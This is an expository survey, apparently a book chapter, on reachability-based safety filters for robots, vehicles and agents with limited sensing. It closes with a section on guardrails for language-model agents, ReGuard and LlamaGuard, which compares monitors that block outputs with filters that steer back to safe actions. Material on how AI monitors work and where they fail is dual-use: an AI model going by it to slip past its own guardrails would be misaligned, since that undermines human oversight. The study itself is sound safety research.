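A four-legged robot that has to jump across a gap has no single recovery manoeuvre like the F-16's pull-up. The right movement depends on its speed, its tilt and the position of every joint, so engineers need something closer to a solution of the full game. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attempts this for the Unitree Go2, a dog-sized robot whose simulated state has 36 dimensions. A grid with only ten points per dimension would have 10³⁶ points, so the paper uses neural networks to approximate the value of the game instead. The approximation does not provide the guarantee that an exact solution would give.

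The robot must cross a gap of 25 centimetres, land and stay on its feet. Home is a set of upright states on the far side, with the feet close to the ground. Oh and colleagues call the task *strict reach-avoid-stay*. The robot must get home without a failure such as a fall, and never leave once it arrives. The ordinary version of the task lets it enter and leave home several times before it settles. The method needs a simulator that returns the next state for a given state, control and disturbance, but it doesn't need equations of motion.

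### Two games, starting with the last

As in Li and colleagues' method for staying home, the first game determines where inside home the robot can stay. Let *g*(*z*) be a safety margin that is negative in failure states, and ℓ(*z*) a margin that is negative outside home. The signs are the reverse of those in the section on differential games, so a high value is now good for the agent. The *stay value* V_S is the largest margin that the agent can guarantee to keep for the whole future, whatever the disturbance:

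V_S(*z*) = min{ *g*(*z*), ℓ(*z*), max_*u* min_*d* V_S(*f*(*z*, *u*, *d*)) }

Here *f*(*z*, *u*, *d*) is the next state, and the equation is a step-by-step version of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. The states where V_S is at least zero form the largest robust invariant set inside home.

The second game has this set as its target. Its forbidden states are the failures and also every state inside home from which the robot could not stay. With *g*_R as a margin that is negative in all of these, the *reach-avoid value* is

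V_R(*z*) = min{ *g*_R(*z*), max{ V_S(*z*), max_*u* min_*d* V_R(*f*(*z*, *u*, *d*)) } }

The braking vehicle illustrates the two stages. Its home is the stretch from −1 to 1, and with wind δ = 0.5 it needs a distance of *v*² to stop from speed *v*. If it enters at −1, it has two units in which to stop, so it can stay only if its speed is at most 1.4. Solving the first game gives this limit, and solving the second gives the states from which the vehicle can slow down to it before arriving. A vehicle that arrives at speed 2 needs four units to stop, so it leaves home on the other side and fails the strict task, even though it could turn round and try again.

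The balloon example in the section on differential games showed that solving a task in stages can give the wrong answer when there is an opponent. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) proves that a closely related construction is exact when an agent must reach a target and avoid failure both before and afterwards. A doctor has a similar task when giving an effective dose of a drug without ever letting it reach a toxic concentration in the kidneys. The paper also shows that an agent that must visit two places in either order cannot always pick the better order in advance, because the opponent may control the order without being able to prevent either visit. For the strict task, Oh and colleagues prove that solving their two games finds every winning state, except possibly some where V_R is exactly zero.

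### Keeping a winning position

The walking program that drives the robot knows nothing about jumping. A safety filter corrects its commands using a *control barrier function*, a function that is negative in every forbidden state and that the agent can always keep from falling too fast. Let Q(*z*, *u*, *d*) be the value that remains after control *u* and disturbance *d*. The filter allows a control only if

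min_*d* Q(*z*, *u*, *d*) ≥ β(V(*z*))

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(*r*) ≤ *r*. If β(*r*) = 0.9*r*, for example, the value can lose at most a tenth of its size per step, so a positive value never becomes negative. Among the allowed controls, the filter picks the one closest to the walking program's command. There is always at least one, because the best control keeps the value from falling at all. The filter uses V_R until the robot enters the stay set and V_S from then on.

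This filter intervenes earlier than one that, like Auto GCAS, waits for the edge of the winning region. The difference matters when the value is approximate. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated 36-dimensional robot had to avoid falling while a trained opponent disturbed it. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the barrier condition, in 38 per cent with a filter that waits, and in 16 per cent without a filter. Both filters would always have succeeded with exact values, so the waiting filter's failures came from errors in the learned values.

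With exact values, the barrier condition guarantees that the robot remains in a winning state and that it stays home once it arrives, but not that it ever arrives. In the terms of the first section, this is maintained ability to return. A program that kept the robot standing still could satisfy the condition forever.

### Jumping and overtaking

Oh and colleagues compared their filter with two others. The *avoid-only* filter only prevents failures, while the *reach-avoid* filter also preserves the robot's ability to get home, but not to stay there. The first test was a simulated jump, during which a trained opponent pushed the robot's body with up to 30 newtons, at any point and in any direction. The second was a race between small cars, in which home meant being at least a car's length ahead of the other car. That car followed a fixed program, and the races had no disturbances. They tested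 each filter on 1,000 jumps and 1,000 races.

| Filter | Jumps without failure | Reached far side | Successful jumps | Races without collision | Overtakes per race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid-only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 98.2% | 1.00 |
| Reach-avoid | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% | 56.8% | 3.59 |
| Strict reach-avoid-stay | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% | 98.0% | 9.63 |

With the avoid-only filter, the robot hardly ever completed a jump and the car stayed stuck behind a slower one, like the train that never requests to cross. The reach-avoid filter got the robot across, but often in a state from which it could not land safely. The full method did better on both tasks and finished the two laps fastest, in 97 seconds on average, compared with 111 and 116. The real robot also made the jump, but Oh and colleagues give no success rate for it.

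Even so, 13 per cent of the simulated jumps failed. Either some started outside the winning region or the networks computed the way across incorrectly, and we can't determine which from the success rate alone.

### Which way an approximation errs

An inner approximation contains only recoverable states. An *outer* approximation contains all the recoverable states and possibly others, so it shows only that the states outside it are unrecoverable. The main methods for large systems differ in which of these they produce.

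| Method | Result compared with the true winning region |
|---|---|
| Robust invariant set or tube | inner |
| Valid robust control barrier function | inner |
| Splitting the system into parts | inner or outer, depending on the task |
| Linear model in new coordinates, averaged inputs | may err either way |
| Linear model in new coordinates, bounded inputs | one inner and one outer set |
| Finite abstraction with two bounds | one inner and one outer set |
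| Neural value function | may err either way |

**Tubes.** Suppose a drone follows a planned path and corrects its position at 0.5 metres per second for every metre of error, while the wind pushes it sideways at up to 0.2 metres per second. At an error of 0.4 metres, the correction matches the strongest wind, so an error that starts below this never exceeds it. The interval from −0.4 to 0.4 is therefore a robust invariant set for the error. Moving this interval along the path traces out a *tube*, and the planner only has to keep the tube clear of obstacles. It will reject any opening narrower than 0.8 metres, even if another strategy would get the drone through. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, note that this caution can reduce performance, and that a planner's limited horizon restricts what it can guarantee.

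**Barrier functions.** Engineers have usually designed barrier functions from known equations of motion. Any valid barrier function defines a robust invariant set, but the set is often smaller than it needs to be. In the earlier of their two papers, Oh and colleagues describe two ways to allow for disturbances. One subtracts a margin large enough to cover the worst effect, and often overestimates that effect. The other computes the worst disturbance for each state and control, which overestimates less but requires a more detailed model. They prove that the exact value function is a barrier function and covers the whole safe region.

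A system with many dimensions can sometimes be split into smaller parts that are solved separately. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) divides a ten-dimensional system into two parts with four dimensions and one with two. This reduces the grid from about 10¹⁷ points to 5.76 million for each of the larger parts and 10,000 for the smallest. With disturbances, the recombined solution may be inexact. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) considers a system that counts as home when either of two parts is home. Solving the parts separately misses states from which an opponent can stop either part but not both, so the result is an inner approximation. If both parts must be home at once, the result may instead include states from which the system can't get home, because the control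 that brings one part home may keep the other away.

Sutavani and Vaidya (2026), in *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary*, look for functions of the state that grow or shrink at a constant rate when neither side intervenes. Using these *Koopman eigenfunctions* as coordinates makes this motion linear. The *Hopf formula* then approximates the value at a single state by solving an optimisation problem, without a grid. But the effects of the control and the disturbance still vary from state to state, and replacing them with averages can overestimate or underestimate the value. To get an inner set, Sutavani and Vaidya assume the weakest control effect and the strongest disturbance effect found anywhere in the region. The opposite assumption gives an outer set.

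The version with averages was applied to a six-dimensional robot arm. A grid solver ran out of memory on this arm with only 21 points per dimension, or 86 million points in total. On a four-dimensional arm, where both methods worked, the averaged version found a larger set of states than the grid solver, so some of the extra states may not be recoverable.

**Finite abstraction.** *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) divides the state space into cells and lists, for each cell and control, every cell that could contain the next state. Its algorithm computes a lower bound on the value by always taking the worst cell on the list, and an upper bound by taking the best. If the lower bound is positive, the system can get home from every state in the cell. If the upper bound is zero or less and the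 system has finitely many controls, it cannot get home from any state in the cell. The algorithm then splits the undecided cells and computes the bounds again.

On systems with two to four dimensions, this method settled between 88.0 and 97.7 per cent of the volume. On a five-dimensional vehicle model, it ran out of memory after settling 11.5 per cent. None of these systems has a disturbance. Adding one would lengthen the lists and leave more cells undecided.

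### Why a trained opponent does not give a proof

For each of their two games, Oh and colleagues train three networks on data from the simulator. A *critic* estimates Q, a fallback policy looks for controls that raise the estimate, and an opponent, which sees the control first, looks for disturbances that lower it. In the first game, training moves the critic's estimate towards

(1 − γ) · *m*(*z*) + γ · min{ *m*(*z*), *q*′ }

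where *m* is the smaller of the two margins, *q*′ is the critic's estimate for the next state, and γ is a number below 1. This is a discounted form of the equation for V_S, which it approaches as γ approaches 1. When the first game is finished, they freeze its value and train the second. The disturbance can stand for more than pushes or wind. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) also uses it for other agents and for errors in the model, such as friction that the model leaves out.

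The theory requires the worst possible disturbance, but the opponent network outputs only one candidate. Suppose a control leaves the robot with a value of 0.2 after that push and −0.1 after a slightly different one. The filter accepts the control, although the second push would make the robot lose. The computed winning region is therefore too large when the opponent is weak, and too small when the fallback policy is weak. Oh and colleagues train the opponent further against many different control policies, which should reduce the overestimate. But the training method is only guaranteed to converge locally, and they warn that their proofs do not automatically extend to learned values.

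Searching harder for failures has the same limitation. Clement and colleagues explain that a gradient-based search explores only a small neighbourhood, so it can report no violation while unsafe states remain elsewhere. They use decision trees to find regions that probably contain violations, and train the network on points from those regions. A separate solver provides the proof by checking two conditions over the entire state space. Every state that the network accepts must be permitted, and the backup controller must lead from accepted states only to accepted states.

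This check is NP-hard. It also covers only one fixed backup and a neural model of the motion without a disturbance, so it proves nothing about states where the model is wrong. The resulting filter had no safety violations in races with a real small-scale car.

### Certifying a way back by sampling

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, accept a small failure rate in exchange for speed. Their simulated robot drives at up to 1 metre per second through an area with unknown obstacles. If its battery runs low or a sensor fails, it must be able to reach a safe disc with a radius of 2 metres within eight seconds. The state has only three dimensions, two for position and one for heading, but the winning region changes whenever the robot discovers an obstacle. A neural network predicts the new value from the updated map,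 and the robot then certifies a region as follows:

1. It draws random states from a region that the network considers recoverable.
2. It simulates the return from each of them without any disturbance.
3. It counts a return as successful only if the path clears the obstacles, and ends inside the disc, by more than the disturbance could displace the robot.
4. From the number of failures, it calculates an upper limit on the share of states in the region that fail.

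The third step makes a trained opponent unnecessary. If the drift is at most *D* and the disturbance turns the robot by at most *a* radians per second, the displacement after *t* seconds is at most

*r*(*t*) = *D* · *t* + ½ · *v* · *a* · *t*²

where *v* is the top speed. The path becomes the centre of a tube that widens with time, and a successful simulation covers every disturbance within the bounds.

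The fourth step uses ordinary statistics. If 5 per cent of the states failed, the chance of drawing 270 in a row without a failure would be less than one in a million. Because the robot tests several regions and keeps the largest that passes, it needs stronger evidence for each one.

Before the robot sets out, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray certify a cautious region for use on any map by simulating 15,000 returns for each candidate. At most 0.5 per cent of returns from this region fail, with a one-in-a-million risk that this bound is wrong. They tested the region with one return on each of 4,000 maps, under random disturbances. Two returns failed because the robot arrived too late, and none ended in a collision. During the journey, the robot certifies a larger region for the current map, with a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent. In tests, these larger regions covered about 78 per cent of the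 true winning region and contained no state outside it. On the finest grid, prediction and certification took 3.1 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for an exact solver.

The certificate covers the worst disturbance, but its failure rate is an average over starting states. If something steers the robot towards the few states that fail, the failure rate can be much higher than 0.5 per cent. Forced return would require every reachable state to pass.

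### How much disturbance to assume

The formula for *r*(*t*) shows how the assumed disturbance limits what the method can certify. Suppose there are no obstacles and the robot already faces the disc. In the experiments, the drift is at most 0.02 metres per second along each axis, or 0.028 with both axes combined, and the disturbance turns the robot by at most 0.01 radians per second. The table multiplies both limits by the same factor. The last column gives the distance from which a robot could return in eight seconds against the worst drift if it kept correcting its course.

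| Factor | Drift (m/s) | Certifiable distance from the disc (m) | Recoverable distance with corrections (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 35.4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

With a factor of 10, the possible displacement reaches 2 metres, the radius of the disc, after 4.1 seconds. From then on, even a robot whose planned position is the centre of the disc might be outside it. The robot covers 4.1 metres in that time, the first 2.1 outside the disc and the last 2 inside. In the last row, the drift equals the robot's top speed, and no strategy can guarantee a return from outside.

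The certified distance shrinks faster than the recoverable one because the certificate assumes that the robot never corrects its course on the way back. This assumption makes the check quick and reduces the certified distance only a little when disturbances are small. The certificate does not apply if a gust causes more drift than the engineer assumed, but if the engineer assumes too much drift, the certified distance soon falls to zero.

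It therefore helps to adjust the bound as measurements come in. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* reports that, for one four-dimensional part of the ten-dimensional system above, recomputing the safe set for new disturbance bounds took 5,752 seconds with the earlier method and 42.3 seconds when starting from the previous solution.

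## A robot that cannot tell which room it is in: returning with limited sensing

The robots in the last section knew their exact state when they chose each move. Real sensors give less information, and a software agent may know its surroundings only through text. An agent with limited sensing must follow a strategy that gives the same move in situations it cannot tell apart.

Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms, *a* and *b*, that look the same. In *a*, the left door leads home and the right door leads into a pit with no way out. In *b*, the doors are swapped. With full information, both rooms are in the winning region, because a robot that knows which room it is in can get home in one move. But if the robot knows only that it is in *a* or *b*, it can't guarantee its return, because each door leads into the pit from one of the rooms.

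If the robot also has a "look" action that reveals which room it is in, it can look first and then choose the door that leads home. Its return is then guaranteed again, but takes two moves instead of one.

This guarantee fails if an opponent can secretly move the robot to the other room after each look. One hidden move is enough if the opponent can choose when to make it. If the robot has looked a hundred times and seen *a* every time, the opponent may still have moved it after the last look, and then the left door leads into the pit. Looking again doesn't help, because the opponent can wait for that look too. The robot can be sure of its room only after a reading has changed, because the opponent has then used its move. An opponent that never moves the robot can therefore keep it from home forever if the robot waits until it is sure.

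### Playing the game on belief sets

An agent's *belief set* contains every state consistent with what it has observed so far. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, give the rule for updating it. After a move, the agent collects every state that the move could lead to from any state in the set. It then discards the states that do not match its next observation.

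The belief sets become the states of a new game. The agent picks a move, the environment picks one of the possible observations, and these two choices determine the next belief set. The agent can always work out its own belief set, so this game has full information, and the backward computation used for the train game solves it. The moves for the two rooms are as follows.

| Belief set | Left | Right | Look |
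|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | {home} or {pit} | {home} or {pit} | {a} or {b} |
| {a} | {home} | {pit} | {a} |
| {b} | {pit} | {home} | {b} |

The winning region starts with {home}, and the first round adds {a} and {b}. The second round adds {a, b}, because looking leads to either {a} or {b} whatever the environment does. If the opponent can switch the rooms after a look, every entry in the last column becomes {a, b}, and {a, b} never joins the winning region.

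The solution is a table that gives a move for each belief set. With full information, the robot needed no memory to get home, but now it has to remember enough to keep its belief set up to date. It must also recognise home when it arrives, which Chatterjee and his co-authors assume by defining goals in terms of observations.

A model with *n* states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty belief sets, which is 1,048,575 for 20 states and about 1.1 trillion for 40. Play may never reach most of them, but deciding whether an agent with limited sensing can force a visit home is complete for exponential time, so every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. If the agent sees everything, the problem takes only polynomial time. Reif (1984) showed in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* that the hardest games of this kind, when described compactly, are complete for doubly exponential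 time. A short description can stand for exponentially many states, as with the twenty railway crossings, and the belief sets add a second exponential.

If the robot can return from a belief set, it can return from every subset by using the same strategy and ignoring the extra knowledge. The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues therefore stores only the largest winning sets, which saves the work of listing all the belief sets. In the example with the look action, {a, b} also represents {a} and {b}.

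Limited sensing can also make coin tosses useful. In one of their examples, the opponent secretly chooses between two states that look alike, and the agent has to guess which one it is in. A wrong guess only delays the agent, because the game then starts again. No fixed rule guarantees success, since an opponent who knows the rule can make every guess wrong. But the opponent has to choose before the coin lands, so an agent that tosses a fair coin each time is right half the time and eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. In the two rooms, where a wrong guess ends in the pit, a coin gets the robot home only half the time.

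### Being able to return without knowing how

With limited sensing, the formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩◇home can mean two things. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *objective* semantics, in which a strategy must succeed from the actual state, from *subjective* semantics, in which the same strategy must succeed from every state the agent considers possible.

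Without the look action, the objective version is true in both rooms. The strategy "go left" succeeds from *a* and "go right" succeeds from *b*, and each gives the same move in both rooms, as it must because the robot cannot tell them apart. The subjective version is false in both rooms because neither strategy succeeds from both. An engineer who checks the objective version could conclude that the robot can return from either room, although no single controller can bring it home from both. The objective version is suitable if the engineer knows the robot's starting state and can design the controller for it.

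### Teams whose members see different things

Belief sets are not enough for a team. If two robots have to coordinate their return but cannot communicate, the first has to consider what the second may have seen, what the second may think the first has seen, and so on, in general with no finite limit.

Alur and colleagues stated in their paper on ATL that model checking is undecidable for such teams if the members have *perfect recall*, meaning they remember everything they have observed, but relied on an unpublished result by Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea proved this formally in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011), using Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. No algorithm can decide for every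 Turing machine whether it will ever halt.

Dima and Ţiplea construct a finite game for any machine. Players 1 and 2 try to keep the play out of an error state forever. Player 3 opposes them and sees everything, while players 1 and 2 each see only one true-or-false signal, which the other cannot see. The formula to check is ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩□ok, where "ok" means the play is not in the error state.

Each play represents one place on the tape, either a cell or a separator between two cells, and Player 3's choices determine which. Together, all the plays possible at a given moment represent the contents of the tape and the position of the head.

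The players' limited views pass information from one place to the next. Suppose the machine's next rule moves the head to the right:

1. In the play for the head's cell, player 1 has to name this rule, because any other move leads to the error state.
2. Player 1 cannot distinguish this play from the one for the separator on the right, and so has to name the same rule there.
3. In the separator's play, player 2 now has to repeat the rule to avoid the error state.
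4. Player 2 cannot distinguish the separator's play from the one for the next cell, and so names the rule there too. This puts the head in the next cell.

For a move to the left, players 1 and 2 swap roles. The team can avoid the error state only by simulating the machine correctly. If the machine halts, the team has no rule to name and loses. The team therefore has a winning strategy exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm that could check the formula in every game could also solve the halting problem.

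The strategies in the proof are easy to compute because each player only has to simulate the machine. Dima and Ţiplea conclude that the undecidability comes mainly from the players' limited information.

Their formula is about avoiding an error state, but deciding whether a team can get home is no easier. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2017), in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall*, point out that Peterson, Reif and Azhar had proved the problem undecidable for teams that have to reach a target. So no program can check whether every such team can force a return, although a program may succeed for particular teams.

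### Limiting memory or ordering the views

The problem becomes decidable if we consider only *memoryless* strategies, which choose a move from the current observation alone, because a finite model has finitely many of them. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard algorithm, which guesses a strategy for the team, deletes every transition the strategy never uses, and checks whether every remaining path satisfies the goal. With this restriction, the problem is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can call a subroutine for NP problems.

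Restricting the robot to memoryless strategies can miss cases where it is able to return. Suppose our robot must put its camera away before going through a door. By the time it chooses, the rooms look the same again, and without memory it must choose the same door in both. One bit of memory would get it home. A memoryless strategy that succeeds still proves that the robot can return, so the method gives an inner approximation of the winning region. The engineer can also add a few bits of memory to the model, since Berthon and colleagues note that the bounded-memory case reduces to the memoryless one.

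The problem becomes much harder when the model is a compact description instead of a list of states. He and his colleagues prove that it is then complete for Pᴺᴱˣᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine for problems in nondeterministic exponential time. This corrects an earlier result that placed it in a lower class. Even deciding whether a team can force the next state into a given set is this hard under subjective semantics, though it needs only polynomial space under objective semantics.

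If the agents need their full memory, the engineer can restrict what they see. Berthon and his co-authors prove that model checking is decidable, even for ATL*, under *hierarchical observation*, where the agents can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as those below it. For example, a drone might receive a ground robot's camera images in addition to its own. The order may change during play, as long as there is one at every moment. The proof by Dima and Ţiplea relies on two players who each see something the other misses, which a hierarchy rules out.

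However, the running time is *nonelementary*, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power 2 to the power *n*, bounds it. A simpler solution is for the team members to share all their observations. This gives them the same information and also makes the problem decidable, but the guarantee then depends on the communication link. If an opponent can jam the link, the members may again have different information.

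### Noisy sensors and an opponent with limited memory

Sensors can also give wrong readings. In a *partially observable stochastic game*, moves have random outcomes, and both sides receive observations that may be wrong. An agent's belief is then a probability for each state instead of a set of possible states. Ramasubramanian, Clark and colleagues note in *Secure Control under Partial Observability with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2019) that there are uncountably many such beliefs, so exact algorithms cannot enumerate them.

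They search instead for *finite-state controllers*, whose memory is a fixed number of internal states. The controller uses its internal state and the latest observation to choose, possibly at random, a move and the next internal state. The adversary has a controller of the same kind, whose size the designer is assumed to know. Once both controllers are fixed, the system is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain eventually enters a group of states it never leaves. The agent's chance of success is the probability that this group contains the states the agent has to keep visiting and none that it has to avoid.

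Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications*, tested this on a 5-by-4 grid. A robot had to visit a target again and again without hitting an obstacle, which is repeated return with an added safety rule. Its moves succeeded with probability 0.8, or 0.6 under attack. The robot observed its position correctly with probability 0.8 and always recognised the target and the obstacles. The adversary had one internal state and knew the robot's strategy. The table gives the probability of success for robots with one to four internal states.

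| Robot's controller | One state | Two states | Three states | Four states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for an adversary, and attacked | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Designed without an adversary, but attacked | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Designed without an adversary, and not attacked | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

An attack halved the success rate of the controllers designed without an adversary. Planning for the attack recovered about half of the loss, but the resulting 57 per cent success rate is far from a guaranteed return. Extra memory helped the robot only a little. When the adversary had two internal states, the robot's success rate fell to between 45 and 48 per cent, so the figures in the table do not hold against an opponent with more memory than the designer assumed.

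The search for controllers can also miss solutions. On a smaller grid, the robot could reach the target with probability 1 from every safe square, but the algorithm could still report finding no solution for small controllers.

### Estimation error as a move of the opponent

For vehicles that move continuously, the usual tool for limited sensing is an *estimator* such as a Kalman filter, which combines a model of the motion with noisy measurements. It produces an estimate of the state and a *covariance matrix* Σ, which describes how large the error is likely to be in each direction. The covariance grows when measurements are poor and shrinks when they are good.

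The simplest approach, solving the differential game as if the state were known and then applying the solution to the estimate, is unsafe for two reasons given in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026). The true state may already make a collision unavoidable by the time the safety filter reacts. Also, because the estimation error keeps changing, a margin that is large enough now may soon be too small. The oil pump controller dealt with a similar problem by tracking how much noise could have accumulated, but its uncertainty followed a fixed schedule within each cycle.

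Paudel and Borquez make the estimate and its covariance part of the state of the game. When a measurement differs from what the estimator expected, the estimate shifts. They let the opponent choose this difference, *e*, within the bound

|*e*ᵢ| ≤ κ√*S*ᵢᵢ, with *S* = *C*Σ*C*ᵀ + *R*

Here *C* describes which parts of the state the sensor measures, *R* is the covariance of the sensor's noise, and κ sets how cautious the controller is. The method also enlarges every obstacle by κ times the standard deviation of the position error in its worst direction. The result is an ordinary Hamilton–Jacobi game with more dimensions.

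If the estimator's errors are normally distributed and Σ describes them correctly, a vehicle moving in two dimensions that this game certifies as safe is outside the true obstacle with probability at least 1 − e^(−κ²/2), which is 98.9 per cent for κ = 3 and 86.5 per cent for κ = 2. The bound applies to each moment separately. For κ = 3, if the errors at a hundred moments were independent, the vehicle's chance of being safe at all of them could be as low as about a third. Paudel and Borquez leave a guarantee for whole journeys to future work.

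Three simulations tested the method. In the first, a vehicle had to escape a pursuer that always turned in the most dangerous direction. In the second, a quadcopter flew past an obstacle in worst-case wind. In the third, a car that could not measure its heading drove past an obstacle, with estimation error as the only danger. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision when κ = 3. For the pursuit, it uses the runs with medium initial uncertainty.

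| Safety filter | Pursuit | Quadcopter | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 100 | 93.4 |
| Treats the estimate as exact | 26.9 | 70.8 | 61.3 |
| Fixed margin for typical uncertainty | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Fixed margin for maximum uncertainty | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Barrier function on estimate and covariance | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Estimation-aware | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

A large fixed margin also prevented all collisions for the quadcopter and the car, but it restricted them more than the estimation-aware method did. The car's filter was active 49 per cent of the time with the maximum margin and 29 per cent with the estimation-aware method, which also reduced the total correction by 36 per cent. In the pursuit, however, the estimation-aware filter intervened in almost every run.

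The car got its position from a beacon whose signal became noisier with distance, so the margin around the obstacle ranged from about 0.3 metres near the beacon to about 1.2 metres far away. Where the car drives affects how accurately it can estimate its position, so driving near the beacon is a gradual version of the "look" action. The estimation-aware game accounts for this because its state includes the covariance.

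The extra dimensions make the game too large to solve on a grid. The covariance of *n* uncertain quantities has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 separate entries, so the car's game grows from three dimensions to nine. Paudel and Borquez therefore train a neural network to approximate the game's value, and its errors can affect the guarantee. They could compare the network with a grid solution only in a part of the pursuit game that reduces to four dimensions, where the network marked between 4 and 9 per cent of the unsafe region as safe.

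All three simulations are about avoiding collisions, where the method enlarges each obstacle by a margin. For a return, it has to shrink the home set by the same margin instead, so that the vehicle counts as home only if it would be there even if its position estimate had a large error. The simulated car stopped when its estimate was within 0.3 metres of the goal, but its true distance was then 0.41 metres on average. The standard deviation of its position there was up to 0.35 metres, which for κ = 3 gives a margin of up to 1.05 metres. A home with a radius of 0.3 metres would shrink to nothing, and the car could never be certified as having arrived. The engineer would have to accept a larger home or put a beacon at the goal.

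## Language-model agents: steering back instead of refusing

A language-model agent receives information as text, such as a web page or a written description of a road, and acts by writing text that other software carries out. Developers usually protect such agents with *guardrails*, programs that check a model's inputs or outputs and block whatever looks harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that blocking can itself cause harm. For example, if an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed and the guardrail blocks its next command, the car keeps going and crashes.

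In a game, refusing is a move that leaves the next step to the environment, so it is safe only if every state the environment can then reach is still in the winning region. A chatbot can safely keep declining to explain how to build a bomb, but if a moving car's controller refuses to act, the car may leave its winning region within a second. A guardrail that checks only the wording of an output therefore cannot determine whether refusing is safe.

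Pandya and colleagues therefore build their guardrail as a safety filter like the F-16's, except that the guardrail's monitor and fallback policy both work from text.

### A safe set behind the text

| Part of the model | In the driving test |
|---|---|
| World state *s* | the car's true position and heading |
| Observation | a text with distances and angles to the obstacles, the goal and the track's edges |
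| Latent state *z* | the language model's internal encoding of recent observations and actions |
| Action *a* | text that software translates into steering |
| Failure margin ℓ(*s*) | the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge, negative after a crash |

The *safe set* contains the latent states from which some policy keeps the margin from ever becoming negative. As in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a value function describes this set. V(*z*) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to avoid failure, and the safe set is where V is at least zero. The value satisfies

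V(*z*) = max_*a* min{ ℓ(*s*′), E[V(*z*′)] }

where *s*′ and *z*′ are the next world state and latent state, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The quantity inside the maximum is Q(*z*, *a*). The monitor lets an action through if its Q is positive. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over and picks the action with the highest Q.

To approximate Q, Pandya and colleagues retrained a small open language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on outcomes from a simulator. A language model already scores every word or word fragment it could write next, and the training turns these scores into values of Q. The training uses a discounted form of the equation, as it did for the four-legged robot. The resulting guardrail, ReGuard, needs no access to the internals of the agent it supervises, so it can protect several different agents.

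### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the first test, a car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles towards the far end of a track. At each step, the controller reads the description and chooses left, straight or right. The table shows how controllers did when they drove the car by themselves.

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on outcomes, sees exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
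| Trained to copy the controller above, sees text | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on the verdicts of a language-model judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Three other untrained models succeeded in 22 to 24 per cent of runs. Training on real outcomes worked, but training on a judge's assessment of each action worked poorly because the judge could not distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the table is better evidence about training signals than about what language models can do.

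The team then used ReGuard as a filter for three Llama models of different sizes, and it gave the highest success rate with each. For comparison, they retrained LlamaGuard, a standard guardrail, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because each simulation ended when it refused to act. The cars it protected reached the goal no more often than unprotected ones. Adding a fallback policy did not help much, even when that policy was the copying controller, which succeeded in 81.9 per cent of runs on its own. LlamaGuard flagged danger when a crash was one step away, too late for any steering to prevent it.

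The second test is a web shop, where the agent must bring a cart's total down to 50 dollars or less and can remove at most five items before checkout. This game is simple enough to solve exactly. With *k* removals left, the cart is recoverable if its total without the *k* most expensive items is at most 50 dollars. Suppose the items cost 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 dollars and the agent has two removals left. Removing the two most expensive items leaves 45 dollars. If the agent removes the 10-dollar item first, the lowest total it can still reach is 60 dollars. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and so did GPT-4o. Three untrained Llama models succeeded with four or five, but eight carts are too few to conclude much from the difference.

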